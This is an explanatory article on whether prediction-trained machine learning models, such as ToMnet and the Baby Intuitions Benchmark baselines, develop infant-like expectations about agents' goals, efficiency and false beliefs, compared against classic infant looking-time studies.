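# Whether machine learning models acquire infant-like expectations about agents from prediction

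## What infants expect of agents and how a model can be tested for it

Before their first birthday, infants have expectations about what other people will do. After seeing a person reach several times for the same toy, they expect her to reach for it again, even if somebody has moved it. If a figure has been going round a wall to get somewhere and the wall disappears, they expect it to go straight there. Developmental psychologists count these expectations among the earliest signs that a child understands agents. An agent is an entity whose behaviour one can predict well by assuming that it pursues goals, such as a person, a cat, or a cartoon triangle that chases another triangle.

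Many machine learning models learn by predicting something, such as the next frame of a video, the next move of a figure on a grid or the next word of a text. By 2018 researchers were adapting infant tests about physical objects for such models, and in 2021 they released benchmarks based on infant tests about agents. The aim is to find out whether learning to predict gives a model the same expectations that infants have. This matters in practice because a machine that works among people needs some grasp of what they are trying to do. It also matters for theory. If very different learners all acquire the concept of an agent just by getting good at prediction, the concept probably reflects something about the world, and human infants are one of many kinds of learner that can acquire it. If they don't, infants may owe the concept to evolution or to having bodies.

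### Two studies with infants

The psychologist Amanda Woodward published the first of the two classic experiments in 1998. An infant sat in front of a small stage that held two toys, such as a ball on the left and a bear on the right. A hand reached in and grasped the ball repeatedly until the infant's interest dropped. Then the experimenter swapped the toys. In one test event, the hand took a new path and grasped the ball in its new place. In the other, it took the old path to the left and grasped the bear.

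The second event looks more like what the infant has already seen, because the same arm moves in the same direction to the same spot on the stage. Nine-month-olds nevertheless looked longer at it, and five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), who rebuilt the test for machines in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, give the usual interpretation that infants expected the hand to go to a preferred object and not to a preferred location. This is goal attribution, the expectation that an agent will keep pursuing the same object when that object is moved.

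Woodward also ran a control in which an inanimate object about the size of the arm touched the toy. Nine-month-olds did not look longer when the object went to the other toy. Infants who were responding only to contact with a different toy should have looked longer in both versions, so the control links the expectation to the hand.

The second experiment, from *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995), used animated shapes instead of hands. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle approach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. After many repetitions, the rectangle disappeared, and the small circle either made the same jump or travelled in a straight line. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had never seen the circle take the straight path.

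Researchers take this study as evidence of an efficiency expectation, meaning that infants expect an agent to reach its goal by the available route that takes the least effort. Gergely and colleagues argued that crediting infants with an understanding of goal-directed action requires a test like this, in which they have to work out the most rational action in a new situation. Simpler perceptual processes could be enough to tell agents from other things. A preference for straight lines doesn't explain the result, because infants who watch an agent move inefficiently from the start, with no obstacle to justify the detour, form no expectation about its path once the scene changes, at least in the original study and some later ones.

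Two members of the team, Csibra and Gergely (1998), later proposed an account of the reasoning behind this in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. The reasoning relates an action, a goal state and the physical constraints. A goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal within the constraints. They call this the principle of rational action. With the rectangle in place, the jump is the shortest open path to the large circle, so "reaching the large circle" explains it. If the rectangle is removed and the goal stays the same, the principle predicts a straight path, even though the infant has not seen that scene before.

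The two experiments are in slight tension over what infants will treat as an agent. In Woodward's, infants did not treat an arm-sized object as one. Yet Csibra and Gergely report that infants read an animated shape as goal-directed even after the experimenters had removed every cue of animacy (being the kind of thing that moves itself and acts), such as self-propelled motion. On their view, infants attribute a goal to a shape if it behaves rationally in its surroundings, whatever it looks like and however it starts to move.

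Researchers disagree about how large infant looking-time effects are and how to interpret them. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) argues that the method requires too many questionable assumptions and that the field should drop it. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants and found that infants looked at unexpected events about two seconds longer than at expected ones, or 1.25 times as long. The effect was smaller after they corrected for publication bias.

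Researchers also disagree about where the ability comes from, and *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) sorts their answers into three. On the core knowledge account, which the paper credits to Elizabeth Spelke, infants have a single set of abstract concepts, including efficiency and goal-directedness, inherited through evolution. Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues hold that infants reason about mental states and expect actions to fit them. (Csibra and Gergely disagree, arguing that the infant needs only the goal and the obstacles as she sees them, and that ideas of wanting and believing come later.) Woodward and others trace the ability to the infant's own experience of acting. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up unaided, look equally at the two outcomes of Woodward's test, which supports this last account. However, *Infants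 rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that infants can infer the goals of reaches they cannot yet perform. A model that only watches has no actions of its own to learn from, so a clear pass by such a model would show that these expectations can be learned without acting, but not that infants learn them that way.

### From looking time to prediction error

Both experiments use violation of expectation, a test that compares an observer's surprise at two outcomes, only one of which breaks the principle in question. The opening clips, or familiarization trials, show how an agent behaves. Of the two outcomes that follow, the one that breaks the principle looks familiar (the old path, the old jump) and the one that respects it looks new. An observer reacting only to visual change will therefore be more surprised by the outcome that respects the principle.

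The same test can be given to anything that forms predictions from the opening clips, as long as there is a way to measure how badly each outcome fits them. For infants the measure is looking time. The clip runs, or its last frame stays up, until the child looks away, typically for two seconds. Models are scored by prediction error instead. In the benchmark of Gandhi and colleagues, the model receives eight familiarization trials, in which a simple shape moves about a grid seen from above, and then the test clip. At each step of the test clip, the model predicts either the next frame or the agent's next move, and the error is the distance between that prediction and what came next.

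That gives one error per step, and a clip needs one number. The benchmark's designers take the largest:

surprise score of a clip = max over steps *t* of error(prediction at *t*, actual event at *t*)

Choosing the maximum makes some sense, because a violation may last only a moment. When the agent turns left towards the wrong toy, all but a few frames are equally easy to predict in both clips. But the designers also say they chose the maximum because averaging gave consistently lower scores, so the published figures present the models' abilities in a favourable light.

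Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the unexpected clip a higher surprise score than the expected clip. For example, if the expected clip scores 0.02 and the unexpected clip scores 0.05, the pair counts as correct. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 0.020 and 0.021 would also count as correct. A model that gets 740 of 1,000 pairs right has an accuracy of 74%, while random guessing would get about 50%.

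Some scenes are harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to the expectation being tested, such as more walls or a longer route, so a raw error of 0.05 cannot be interpreted on its own. The two clips in a pair share most of these difficulties, so comparing their errors removes much of their effect. Saying that a model "expects" an outcome means only that its error is lower on that outcome than on the alternative, and does not imply that the model feels surprise.

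The measure has to be adapted for other models. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) study a network whose encoder turns video into a compact internal description. Another part of the network predicts the description of upcoming frames instead of their pixels. Their surprise score is the distance between the predicted description and the one the encoder produces once the frames arrive. They could not compute this distance for models that answer in text, so they showed those models both videos and asked which was impossible. This is a rather different test, because a model might register a violation internally but fail to report it, or pick the right clip by reasoning about what the questioner has in mind.

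The parallel with infants is inexact in other ways too. An infant result is a difference between average looking times across a group of children who each see a handful of clips, whereas a pairwise accuracy comes from a single model over many pairs and ignores the size of each difference. Stojnić and colleagues put both on one scale by standardising the models' average surprise scores and the infants' average looking times within each task. They also provided infant data for the comparison, while most machine benchmarks have no human data. Eleven-month-olds who watched the grid-world clips showed both the goal expectation and the efficiency expectation.

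Infants seem to respond to visual novelty and to broken expectations by partly separate routes. Kunin and colleagues found that infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to visually new events but no more strongly to unexpected ones. A model's prediction error combines odd pixels and odd behaviour in one number, so only the design of the test pair can separate them.

### What a low, middling or high score means

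A model with no expectation either way would have the higher error on the unexpected clip in about half the pairs, for a score of about 50%. With 1,000 pairs, its score would fall within roughly three points of 50% nineteen times out of twenty. A score of 26% is far outside that range, so a model that gets it must be following a rule that reliably gives the wrong answer.

One model in the 2021 benchmark study, trained by behavioural cloning (learning to predict an agent's next action from recorded examples), scored 26.3% on the grid-world version of Woodward's test. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the model's error was higher when the agent went to its usual object in a new place. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the model had encoded a preferred location. The preferred object always lay in roughly the same area during familiarization, so a preference for the location fitted the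 evidence as well as a preference for the object. If the labels on the two outcomes were swapped, the same model would score 73.7%. Infants in Woodward's study faced the same ambiguity but expected the agent to go to the same object.

A score near 50% may mean that the model has no expectation about what the agent will do, or that it has a firm expectation based on a factor the test balances out. For example, a model that always predicts a move to the nearer object will score about 50% if the preferred object is the nearer one in half of the pairs, however confident each prediction is.

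High scores need the most careful interpretation because a model can reach them through shortcuts, simple regularities that give the right answer without the concept under test. In a world where agents always head straight for an object whenever they can, a model can pass the vanished-obstacle test by predicting the shortest open path for anything that moves. It would not need to link the detour during familiarization to the obstacle that justified it. One check is to show an agent that wandered for no reason from the start and see whether the model's prediction changes. However, according to Stojnić and colleagues, earlier studies suggest that infants form no expectation of efficiency for such an agent when an old obstacle disappears, but do form one when a new obstacle appears. So it is not always obvious which answer a model should give to count as infant-like.

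### The question in three parts

Whether a model understands agents is too broad a question for these tests, but it can be split into three narrower ones: whether the model distinguishes agents from things that are merely pushed around, whether it attributes goals to agents, and whether it expects them to act efficiently.

Machine tests often don't require the model to work out which entity is the agent. Some give the model privileged input (information that raw observation does not supply), such as a label identifying the agent. Others have only one moving shape on the grid, so the model can treat whatever moves as the agent. Infants in Woodward's control condition had a harder task because the hand and the inanimate object both moved and both touched the toy.

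A model can have one of the other two expectations, efficient action and lasting goals, without having both. For example, a network might predict that an agent will take the shortest path to the nearest object, without representing any lasting goal. Another might predict the right object but not how the agent will get there. A benchmark that reports one average over both expectations can hide this separation. On Csibra and Gergely's account, the separation would itself be a sign that the model lacks what infants have, because they hold that infants use a single inference for both, identifying the goal by asking which end state would make the observed path sensible.

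### Why prediction might produce a concept of agent

AI alignment researchers use the term natural abstraction for a concept that many different learners would arrive at because it summarises what matters for prediction. "Tree" is a plausible example. Someone who knows that a thing is a tree can predict that it has roots and leaves and will stay in place, without tracking its cells, so any competent observer of forests would probably find the category useful. Researchers have tried to define natural abstractions formally, but the informal idea is enough to see why "agent" is a candidate.

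On a grid of 100 squares, an agent and an object can occupy different squares in 9,900 arrangements, each with its own route from the agent to the object. Adding walls makes the number enormous. A predictor could in principle store each route separately, or it could store the rule "goes to the object by the shortest open route", which covers all of them, including routes for arrangements it has never encountered. If there are two objects and the agent always pursues the same one, one more bit of information identifying that object is enough to predict where the agent will end up on every later occasion. Because a goal describes many trajectories compactly, learning it helps a predictor with limited capacity and varied data.

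The argument's weak point is its assumption of "varied data". Training on prediction favours the simplest summary that fits what the learner has seen. If the red object is always on the left, "goes left" fits as well as "goes to the red object" and is simpler to compute. Prediction therefore pushes a learner towards goals only if goals and their simpler substitutes lead to different predictions often enough to matter. Even that may not be enough. The model that scored 26.3% was trained on clips of agents pursuing objects across varied locations, but it still relied on location at test.

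An agent may cover only a small patch of a video frame, so a model that predicts every pixel can have low total error while being wrong about where the agent is heading. The network of Garrido and colleagues instead predicts an internal description of the scene. This is meant to help, since the encoder can keep what is predictable and discard low-level detail. Whether it also keeps information about agents' goals has to be tested. The tests by Garrido and colleagues cover the physics of objects, such as whether a hidden object continues to exist, but not agents.

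### Three things "from prediction" can mean

Researchers who say a model learned something from prediction may mean quite different kinds of training, and how much a success would prove depends on which kind was used.

The narrowest kind of training uses only clips of agents. The 2021 benchmark's "background training" consists of 28,000 episodes in which shapes move to objects, stick with one object over another, or use a key to get out of an enclosure. These episodes show only expected outcomes, so the model never sees a violation before the test. The test combines elements that appear separately in training, where the agent travels a long way to a single object in one set of episodes and chooses between two objects right next to it in another. This gives good control over what the model has seen. But every clip contains an agent, and people who had goals in mind wrote the program that generated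 its behaviour. Passing the test therefore shows that a model can extract goals when almost everything it sees is goal pursuit, but not that it can discover agents in a world made up mostly of other things.

Training on natural video comes closer to that. Garrido and colleagues trained their network to fill in hidden regions of ordinary footage, with no component designed for objects or agents and no examples from the tests. People and animals appear in such footage alongside furniture, weather and traffic, with nothing to mark them as agents. If a model trained this way came to expect agents to pursue goals, that would be fairly strong evidence that prediction alone is enough to produce the expectation. The footage is still not a neutral sample of the world, because people choose what to film and tend to film other people doing things on purpose.

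Large multimodal models, which take in images or video and answer in words, also train by prediction, but they learn mainly from human text. That text is full of wanting, trying, looking for and giving up, described by people who have had the concept of an agent since infancy. If one of these models passes Woodward's test, it may have discovered independently that goals summarise behaviour well, or it may have picked up the idea from the text. The difference hardly matters for building useful systems, but it matters a lot for the claim that any good predictor would arrive at the concept, because a model that copies the idea from humans is not independent evidence for that claim.

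## ToMnet, a network trained to predict grid-world agents

ToMnet, the "theory of mind network" that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) described in *Machine Theory of Mind*, was an early attempt to learn a model of agents from prediction alone. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute mental states, such as wants and beliefs, to others. Earlier programs that inferred what an agent wanted relied on a hand-written model of agents as roughly rational planners. Rabinowitz and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained a neural network without such a model to predict what simulated agents would do next.

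### What the network receives and predicts

The agents move around mazes of 11 by 11 squares that contain walls and coloured objects. At each step an agent can go up, down, left or right, or stay put, and an episode usually ends when it steps on one of the objects. ToMnet receives recordings of one agent's past episodes in other mazes, then a new maze with that agent in it, and has to predict how the agent will behave there. Its input includes the whole maze and every move, but not the agent's rewards, how far the agent can see or which agent it is.

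ToMnet has three parts. The character net reads the past episodes one at a time, turns each into a short list of numbers and adds up the results:

character embedding of an agent = *f*(episode 1) + *f*(episode 2) + … + *f*(episode *N*)

Here *f* is a neural network and *N* is the number of past episodes. The sum is a vector, usually of two or eight numbers, that summarises how this agent has behaved so far. The order of the episodes doesn't affect the sum, so the embedding represents an agent's character as constant across episodes. Evidence also accumulates, because ten episodes that point the same way give a vector of greater magnitude than one does. An agent with no recorded past gets an embedding of zeros.

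The mental-state net takes as input the current episode so far and the character embedding. It outputs 32 numbers for each square of the maze, which can encode information that the current frame doesn't show, such as what the agent has already walked past. The simpler experiments don't use the mental-state net.

The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze. In most experiments it predicts the agent's next move, which objects the agent will have consumed by the end, and which squares it will occupy along the way, with nearer moments counting for more. For the next move, the training loss is:

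loss = −log(probability that the network gave to the move the agent actually made)

The penalty is 0.22 if the network assigned a probability of 80% to the move the agent made, and 2.30 if it assigned 10%. The other two predictions have similar penalties, and all three count equally. Training adjusts the network's three parts together to reduce the total penalty. Nobody specifies what the embeddings should contain, so they hold whatever helps with prediction.

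ToMnet trains on agents drawn from a large population, so memorising individuals helps little. Its weights are shared across all agents and come to reflect what the population has in common, while the embedding, which it computes afresh for each agent, captures what is particular to that agent. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn about a new individual from a few observations. An infant in Woodward's experiment is in a similar position, since it arrives with general expectations about hands and learns from several reaches which toy this hand goes for.

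### Random agents and the ideal predictor

The agents in the first experiment pursued nothing. Each had fixed probabilities for the five actions, whatever the maze looked like, so that one might nearly always step left and another might wander. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how lopsided they are. At α = 0.01, most agents repeat a single action. At α = 3, they mix their actions. For each setting, the team generated 1,000 agents and trained a ToMnet to predict an agent's opening move in a new maze, after seeing between zero and ten of its moves elsewhere. (Here a recurrent network combined the episodes, instead of a sum.)

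For such simple agents the best possible prediction has a formula. If an agent has made a particular move in *n* of *N* observed cases, then:

best estimate of its probability = (*n* + α) / (*N* + 5α)

After seeing an agent step left once, an ideal observer gives another step left a probability of 1.01/1.05, or about 96%, if α = 0.01, and 4/16, or 25%, if α = 3. ToMnet's probabilities were close to the ideal observer's. A network trained on one population of agents did worse on agents from another, and a network trained on a mixture learned to predict both kinds.

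The team says this result is unsurprising, since neural networks can generally learn such inferences. The embedding grouped these aimless agents neatly by their most frequent move. So in the later experiments, a character embedding that sorts individuals is not by itself evidence that the network expects agents to have goals.

### Goal-seeking agents

The next mazes held four objects in random places. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects, with one usually worth far more than the others. The penalty was 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents computed the best plan for their rewards, so they took the route with the lowest total penalty to their chosen object.

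When ToMnet was given one complete past episode, its predictions for a new maze matched the agents' behaviour in the published examples, though the paper gives no accuracy figure for this version. In a harder version, the network received a single move from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved as the number of episodes rose. With no past episodes, it predicted that an agent would leave the corners and would take an object if only one was within reach. The network represented each agent with a two-number embedding, and these embeddings grouped agents by preferred object even when the network had trained only on predicting the next move.

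This comes fairly close to goal attribution. Unlike the familiarization trials in the grid-world version of Woodward's test, ToMnet's mazes put the objects somewhere new in every episode of the same agent, so a preference for a place does not fit the evidence. The experiment doesn't test what the network would do with ambiguous evidence like that shown to Woodward's infants.

The evidence that ToMnet expects agents to act efficiently is weaker. Every agent planned optimally, so simply assuming the shortest path would have worked well for prediction, and Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test the network on an agent that made pointless detours.

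A third version did involve some weighing of effort. The team raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which then mostly settled for the nearest object. One past episode was enough for ToMnet to adjust its predictions. If an agent had passed up closer objects for a distant one, the network predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in the new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network predicted with less certainty that it would take a nearby one again. The lower certainty makes sense, because the nearest object may not have been the agent's favourite. Of all the paper's results, this one is closest to the inference that Csibra and Gergely describe, because the same kind of outcome supports different conclusions depending on how much effort it took to reach.

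### Three species of trained agent

Rabinowitz and colleagues then replaced the hand-coded planners with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. These agents had to visit a subgoal square before consuming their preferred object. The researchers trained three "species" of agent. The first was blind and received only its own last action and reward, but it had a memory. The second saw a 5-by-5 window of squares around itself but had no memory, and the third had both the window and a memory.

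ToMnet was trained on 120 such agents and tested on 120 new ones. Each set was somewhat less varied than its size suggests, because it came from only 30 separately trained networks. The team turned each network into four agents by permuting which colour it treated as its favourite.

To find out which parts of ToMnet mattered, the researchers trained versions without them. The losses on the new agents were as follows (lower is better):

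| Parts included besides the prediction net | Next move | Objects consumed | Squares occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A next-move loss of 1.12 corresponds to a probability of about 33% for the true move on a typical step, and a loss of 0.73 to about 48%. Guessing evenly among the five actions would give 20%, a loss of 1.61. Most of the improvement in predicting what an agent will consume comes from knowing its past, while predicting its next move also depends a good deal on what has happened in the current episode. Giving the full network another agent's character embedding raised the next-move loss to 1.69, slightly worse than even guessing, so the network clearly relied on the embedding.

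The team could see no structure in the embedding when it had eight numbers, and the network trained poorly when it had two. They then added a penalty on the amount of information the embedding carries, a technique called a variational information bottleneck. With the penalty, two of the eight numbers encoded an agent's species, two encoded its preferred object, and the other four carried no information. The embedding did not encode preferences for blind agents, because their behaviour revealed none.

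The network also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, those that explored by following the wall on their right and those that followed the wall on their left. It was given no labels for species, preference or wall-following style. The researchers could read the layout only when the network was trained with the penalty, not on prediction alone. This fits the idea that predictors represent goals because goals describe behaviour briefly.

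### An object moves while the agent is away

The paper's best-known claim concerns false beliefs. In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches a doll called Sally hide a marble and leave the room. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble, and the child says where Sally will look for it. A child who chooses the original place shows some understanding that Sally can have a false belief.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a grid-world version of the Sally-Anne false-belief test. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four other objects had a 10% chance of instantly trading places. An agent with a 5-by-5 window could observe only two squares in each direction, so if the swap happened beyond that range, its next move was the same as if there had been no swap.

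The team forced each agent along a route where it saw its preferred blue object, moved away to the subgoal and could then turn back. ToMnet's input covered the whole maze, including swaps that the agent missed. The team measured how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back. For the agents, swaps within two squares reduced it greatly, while swaps further away had no effect. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern.

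The team also looked at swaps in ordinary test mazes that nobody had arranged by hand. The pattern held, but the boundary was less sharp, because ToMnet predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the next move. Over longer stretches, it correctly predicted that agents would change course after finding their object gone. When the population included agents with windows from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, the network adjusted its predictions to how far each agent could see, which it had to infer from past behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that ToMnet had implicitly learned that agents act on their own picture of the world, even when it is mistaken.

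### Belief or distance

In the main experiment, the training data contained swaps at the same 10% rate, so the network could have learned from examples what agents do after a swap they miss. The team therefore trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where objects never moved, then tested it with swaps. Its results in the ordinary mazes were qualitatively identical to the first network's. The researchers call this their most surprising finding.

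This control rules out the possibility that ToMnet had only memorised reactions to swaps. It also counts against the possibility that ToMnet simply found the preferred object in the current frame and predicted that the agent would head for it. That strategy would have worked in mazes without swaps, but after a swap, a network using it would have predicted that the agent would immediately head for the object's new location, however far away it was.

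However, the control does not rule out another strategy. An agent that sees two squares ahead chooses its next move from what is close by and what it remembers. Distant squares therefore help little in predicting that move, and the network may learn to give them little weight whether or not its training includes swaps. At test, a distant swap changes only distant squares, so the prediction barely changes. The network would have learned something like "agents with short sight do not react to distant changes", without recording where the agent thinks the object is.

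The tests make it hard to rule out that the network simply ignores distant squares. Both compare a prediction made after a swap with one made without it, so a network that ignored distant squares would show no difference after a distant swap, which is the right answer. The swap always happens when the agent reaches the subgoal, so the distant squares are also the ones the agent cannot see. A better test would separate distance from visibility. For example, one agent could watch its object move and then walk off, while another walks equally far and misses the move. Only the second has a false belief, but a rule based on distance would treat them alike. It would also help to include agents that had never seen their preferred object, since they too would fail to react to a distant swap, but from ignorance rather than a false belief. The tests used only episodes in which the agent had seen the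 object.

A crude distance rule can't explain all of ToMnet's predictions. To predict that an agent will continue on its course at first and correct itself later, the network must use the object's true position for the longer forecast but not for the next move. It must also set the rule's distance separately for each agent. So ToMnet probably learned how far each agent's information reaches and how the agent's behaviour depends on that, which is part of what people know about one another. The evidence doesn't show that it stored where the agent believed the object was separately from where it really was.

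Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, raise the same worry about deep-learning work on theory of mind in general. They suggest that a network might solve simulated false-belief tests, among other tasks, from positions and distances, though they don't claim that any network did. They also note that psychologists have argued for years over whether infants and chimpanzees pass such tests by using similar shortcuts. They recommend looking inside the networks. For ToMnet, one could freeze a version trained only on behaviour and check whether a simple readout of the mental-state embedding recovers the place where the agent last saw its object, including when the object is no longer there. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) still cites shortcuts as a main difficulty for deep-learning models.

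### Training on belief labels

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet to predict agents' beliefs explicitly. They gave the reinforcement-learning agents an extra output that estimated, at each step, where every object was. For each object, this output gave a probability for each of the maze's 121 squares and for "absent". ToMnet then learned to predict these outputs from the agents' visible behaviour.

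ToMnet learned to distinguish agents by what they could have noticed. Agents with narrow windows reported more false beliefs after swaps, and ToMnet predicted this, though its predictions again changed gradually at the edge of the agents' sight. In its embeddings, blind agents and those with 3-by-3 windows were distinct, while 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 agents overlapped, presumably because a slightly wider view rarely changes what an agent does.

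The belief reports in the training data give the network access to other minds that people don't have, as Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a learner might use its own beliefs as examples instead. The experiment shows that behaviour contains enough information to recover an agent's beliefs when a network is trained on the correct answers. It doesn't test whether a network would learn to represent beliefs without them. The reports were also a second readout from the internal memory that produced the agents' actions, and did not drive those actions.

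*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) follows up that suggestion with an observer that has only limited data on beliefs and learns about them from its own decisions. The paper reports that learning about beliefs and learning about intentions support each other. The learner's own experience of acting would then have a role much like the one it has in Woodward's account of infants.

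### What the set-up supplied

ToMnet had a good deal of help even in the experiments without belief labels. Its input represented each maze as a stack of layers, with one for the walls, one for each object and one reserved for the agent. So the network never had to discover which entity was the agent, and nothing else moved apart from the swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues list distinguishing animate from inanimate things as future work.

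The researchers also grouped the recordings by agent, so when the character net adds up several episodes, they all show the same agent. The architecture then reserves a place for whatever those episodes have in common. The idea that agents have lasting characters is therefore partly built into the design, though the network had to learn what those characters consist of.

In *Theory of Machine Networks*, Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018) used such an embedding for cars, which have no minds. They trained a simplified relative of ToMnet on cars in a racing simulator. The network received the throttle, brake and steering inputs together with the resulting movement, and had to predict how the car would move next. After training on 42 cars, it predicted the movement of 12 unfamiliar ones with a mean squared error of 0.008, compared with 0.004 on the training cars. Its embeddings of heavy SUVs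 were close together, as were those of light track cars. The paper reports no comparison with a network that lacked the embedding, so it is unclear how much the embedding helped. Still, the example suggests that a network of this general design will characterise anything that behaves consistently and differs from one individual to the next, whether or not it has desires.

Finally, the test agents and mazes were new, but they came from the same programs that generated the training data. The main exception is the mazes without swaps. Predictions got worse in the random-agent experiment, which hints at the effect of changing the population of agents. Benchmarks modelled on infant studies later included ToMnet-style networks as baselines, partly to test them in situations unlike their training data.

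ToMnet also differs from infants in how much data it received. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet used 32 million training samples to reach roughly the goal inference of a six-month-old, and that an infant who learned the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The total matches the 2 million training steps, with 16 samples each, in the ToMnet paper. The comparison is a little unfair to ToMnet. The "labels" in the goal experiments are what the agent went on to do, which an infant can also see, and the team did not tune the network's settings, so it might have managed with fewer samples. Even so, no infant sees anything like that number of completed actions.

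### Follow-ups since 2018

Some later researchers repeated the grid-world experiments with other kinds of learner. Mao and colleagues describe CogToM, a 2020 model that predicts agents' behavior from stored past instances, based on a psychological theory of how people decide from experience. On similar 11-by-11 mazes with four objects, it accurately predicted agents' targets and paths after few observations. Its designers also gave it a Sally-Anne test. Because CogToM learns quite differently from ToMnet, its success suggests that the regularities in such mazes are easy to find, though these mazes, like ToMnet's, have designated agents with fixed preferences.

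*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the observer sees everything. Its observer belongs to a team in a simulated kitchen and makes predictions about its teammates from its own partial view. To handle varying numbers of episodes, its character net averages the encoded episodes, whereas ToMnet adds them. Unlike a sum, an average does not grow with consistent evidence, which is a small loss if the observer should be more confident after ten episodes than after one. The network is also trained on the true answers to predict whether each teammate values or dislikes particular aspects of the task.

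*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) relies even more on labels. Its network identifies a partner's intentions in the cooking game Overcooked from a fixed list, which includes fetching an onion from the pile. The game supplies the correct intention for each training example. This is sensible for a cooperative machine, but it moves away from the question that made ToMnet interesting, because the designers have already decided what goals the partner can have.

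Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, studied the false-belief problem in text. They trained a small language model only on Sally-Anne stories with questions about what one character believes, and it learned to answer these almost perfectly. When they then asked it about beliefs about beliefs, it chose the right one of three containers 56% to 79% of the time, depending on the story's complexity, compared with 33% for random guessing.

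Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a model could beat it by treating the nested question as the simple one and being right whenever the two answers agree. Consistent with this, accuracy was about the same with four containers as with three, although guessing should succeed less often with four. Either way, the model learned from correct answers about beliefs, so the result concerns how well it generalises a taught concept, not whether predicting behaviour produces that concept.

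Researchers also disagree about whether learning from behaviour without built-in assumptions is the right approach. A review, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), says that ToMnet can infer goals, costs, perception and, "to a certain extent", false beliefs. It argues that a learner probably needs some prior structure about rational action, citing evidence that standard networks have trouble separating appearance from reality. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes that an observer first model others as copies of itself, which ToMnet cannot do because it has no self to copy, and then revise the copies as evidence comes in.

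*Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) points out that ToMnet's training data included no people. The agents in the data were programs, and each had a single favourite object, which never changed.

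## The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, given to infants and to neural networks

ToMnet's test agents came from the same programs as its training data, and a network can do well on such a test without learning anything that carries over to a different kind of scene. Gandhi and colleagues give this as a reason for building the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), whose test scenes deliberately differ from its training scenes. The test scenes also follow the infant literature closely enough that babies can watch the same clips. In 2023 an overlapping team, Stojnić and colleagues, reported how babies responded to them.

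### The five tasks

All the clips show a 10-by-10 grid from above. The shapes on it have no eyes or limbs, and little besides their behaviour distinguishes agents from objects. The designers generated 1,000 episodes for each of five tasks. Each episode has eight familiarization trials and two alternative endings.

The preference task is the grid version of Woodward's experiment. The efficiency task is the grid version of the vanished obstacle, and it has three parts. In the first, the agent repeats its old detour after the wall has moved or disappeared. In the second, the detour takes exactly as long as the direct path, so an observer can't tell the endings apart by duration. The third compares the detour of an agent that used to be efficient with that of an agent that wandered from the start, with no wall in its way. The designers label only the previously efficient agent's detour unexpected.

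The other tasks go beyond the two classic studies. In the multi-agent task, an agent chooses the same one of two objects eight times, though the objects' positions vary widely. Then either the original agent or a new one goes to the other object. This should be surprising from the original agent, but the observer has no basis for predicting what the new agent will do. In other pairs of clips, the two agents go to the original agent's preferred object, which should be less surprising from the original agent. The inaccessible-goal task begins the same way. At test, the agent goes to its less preferred object, in one clip because walls enclose its preferred object and in the other for no visible reason.

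In the instrumental task, a green barrier blocks the object. The agent fetches a triangular key and puts it into a lock, the barrier disappears, and the agent goes to the object. At test, the barrier may be absent, present but not in the way, or blocking the object as before. The agent needs the key only if the barrier blocks the object.

### The preference task, clip by clip

Suppose the agent is a grey circle that starts at the bottom of the grid, with a red object at the upper left and a blue one at the upper right. In the first clip, the circle moves up and left and stops at the red object. In the second, the objects have shifted slightly, and the circle again goes to the red one. The remaining six clips are much the same. The colours and positions in this example are invented, but the benchmark does fix the agent's starting point and keep each object in roughly the same area.

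The test uses the two object positions from one of the opening clips but swaps the objects, so blue is now at the upper left and red at the upper right. In the expected ending, the circle goes right, along a path it has not taken before, and stops at red. In the unexpected ending, it takes its usual path to the left and stops at blue.

At least two descriptions fit the opening clips. The circle may go to the red object, or it may go to whatever is at the upper left. Both predict all eight clips equally well, so by Bayes' rule the clips leave the odds between them unchanged:

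odds of "red" against "upper left" after the clips = odds before the clips × 1

An observer who favours one description must therefore have favoured it before seeing the clips. An infant's preference could come from eleven months of life and whatever evolution supplied, and a network's from its background training. If a network predicts a left turn, the reason is that it started with a different assumption from the infant's, not that it made an error in processing the eight clips.

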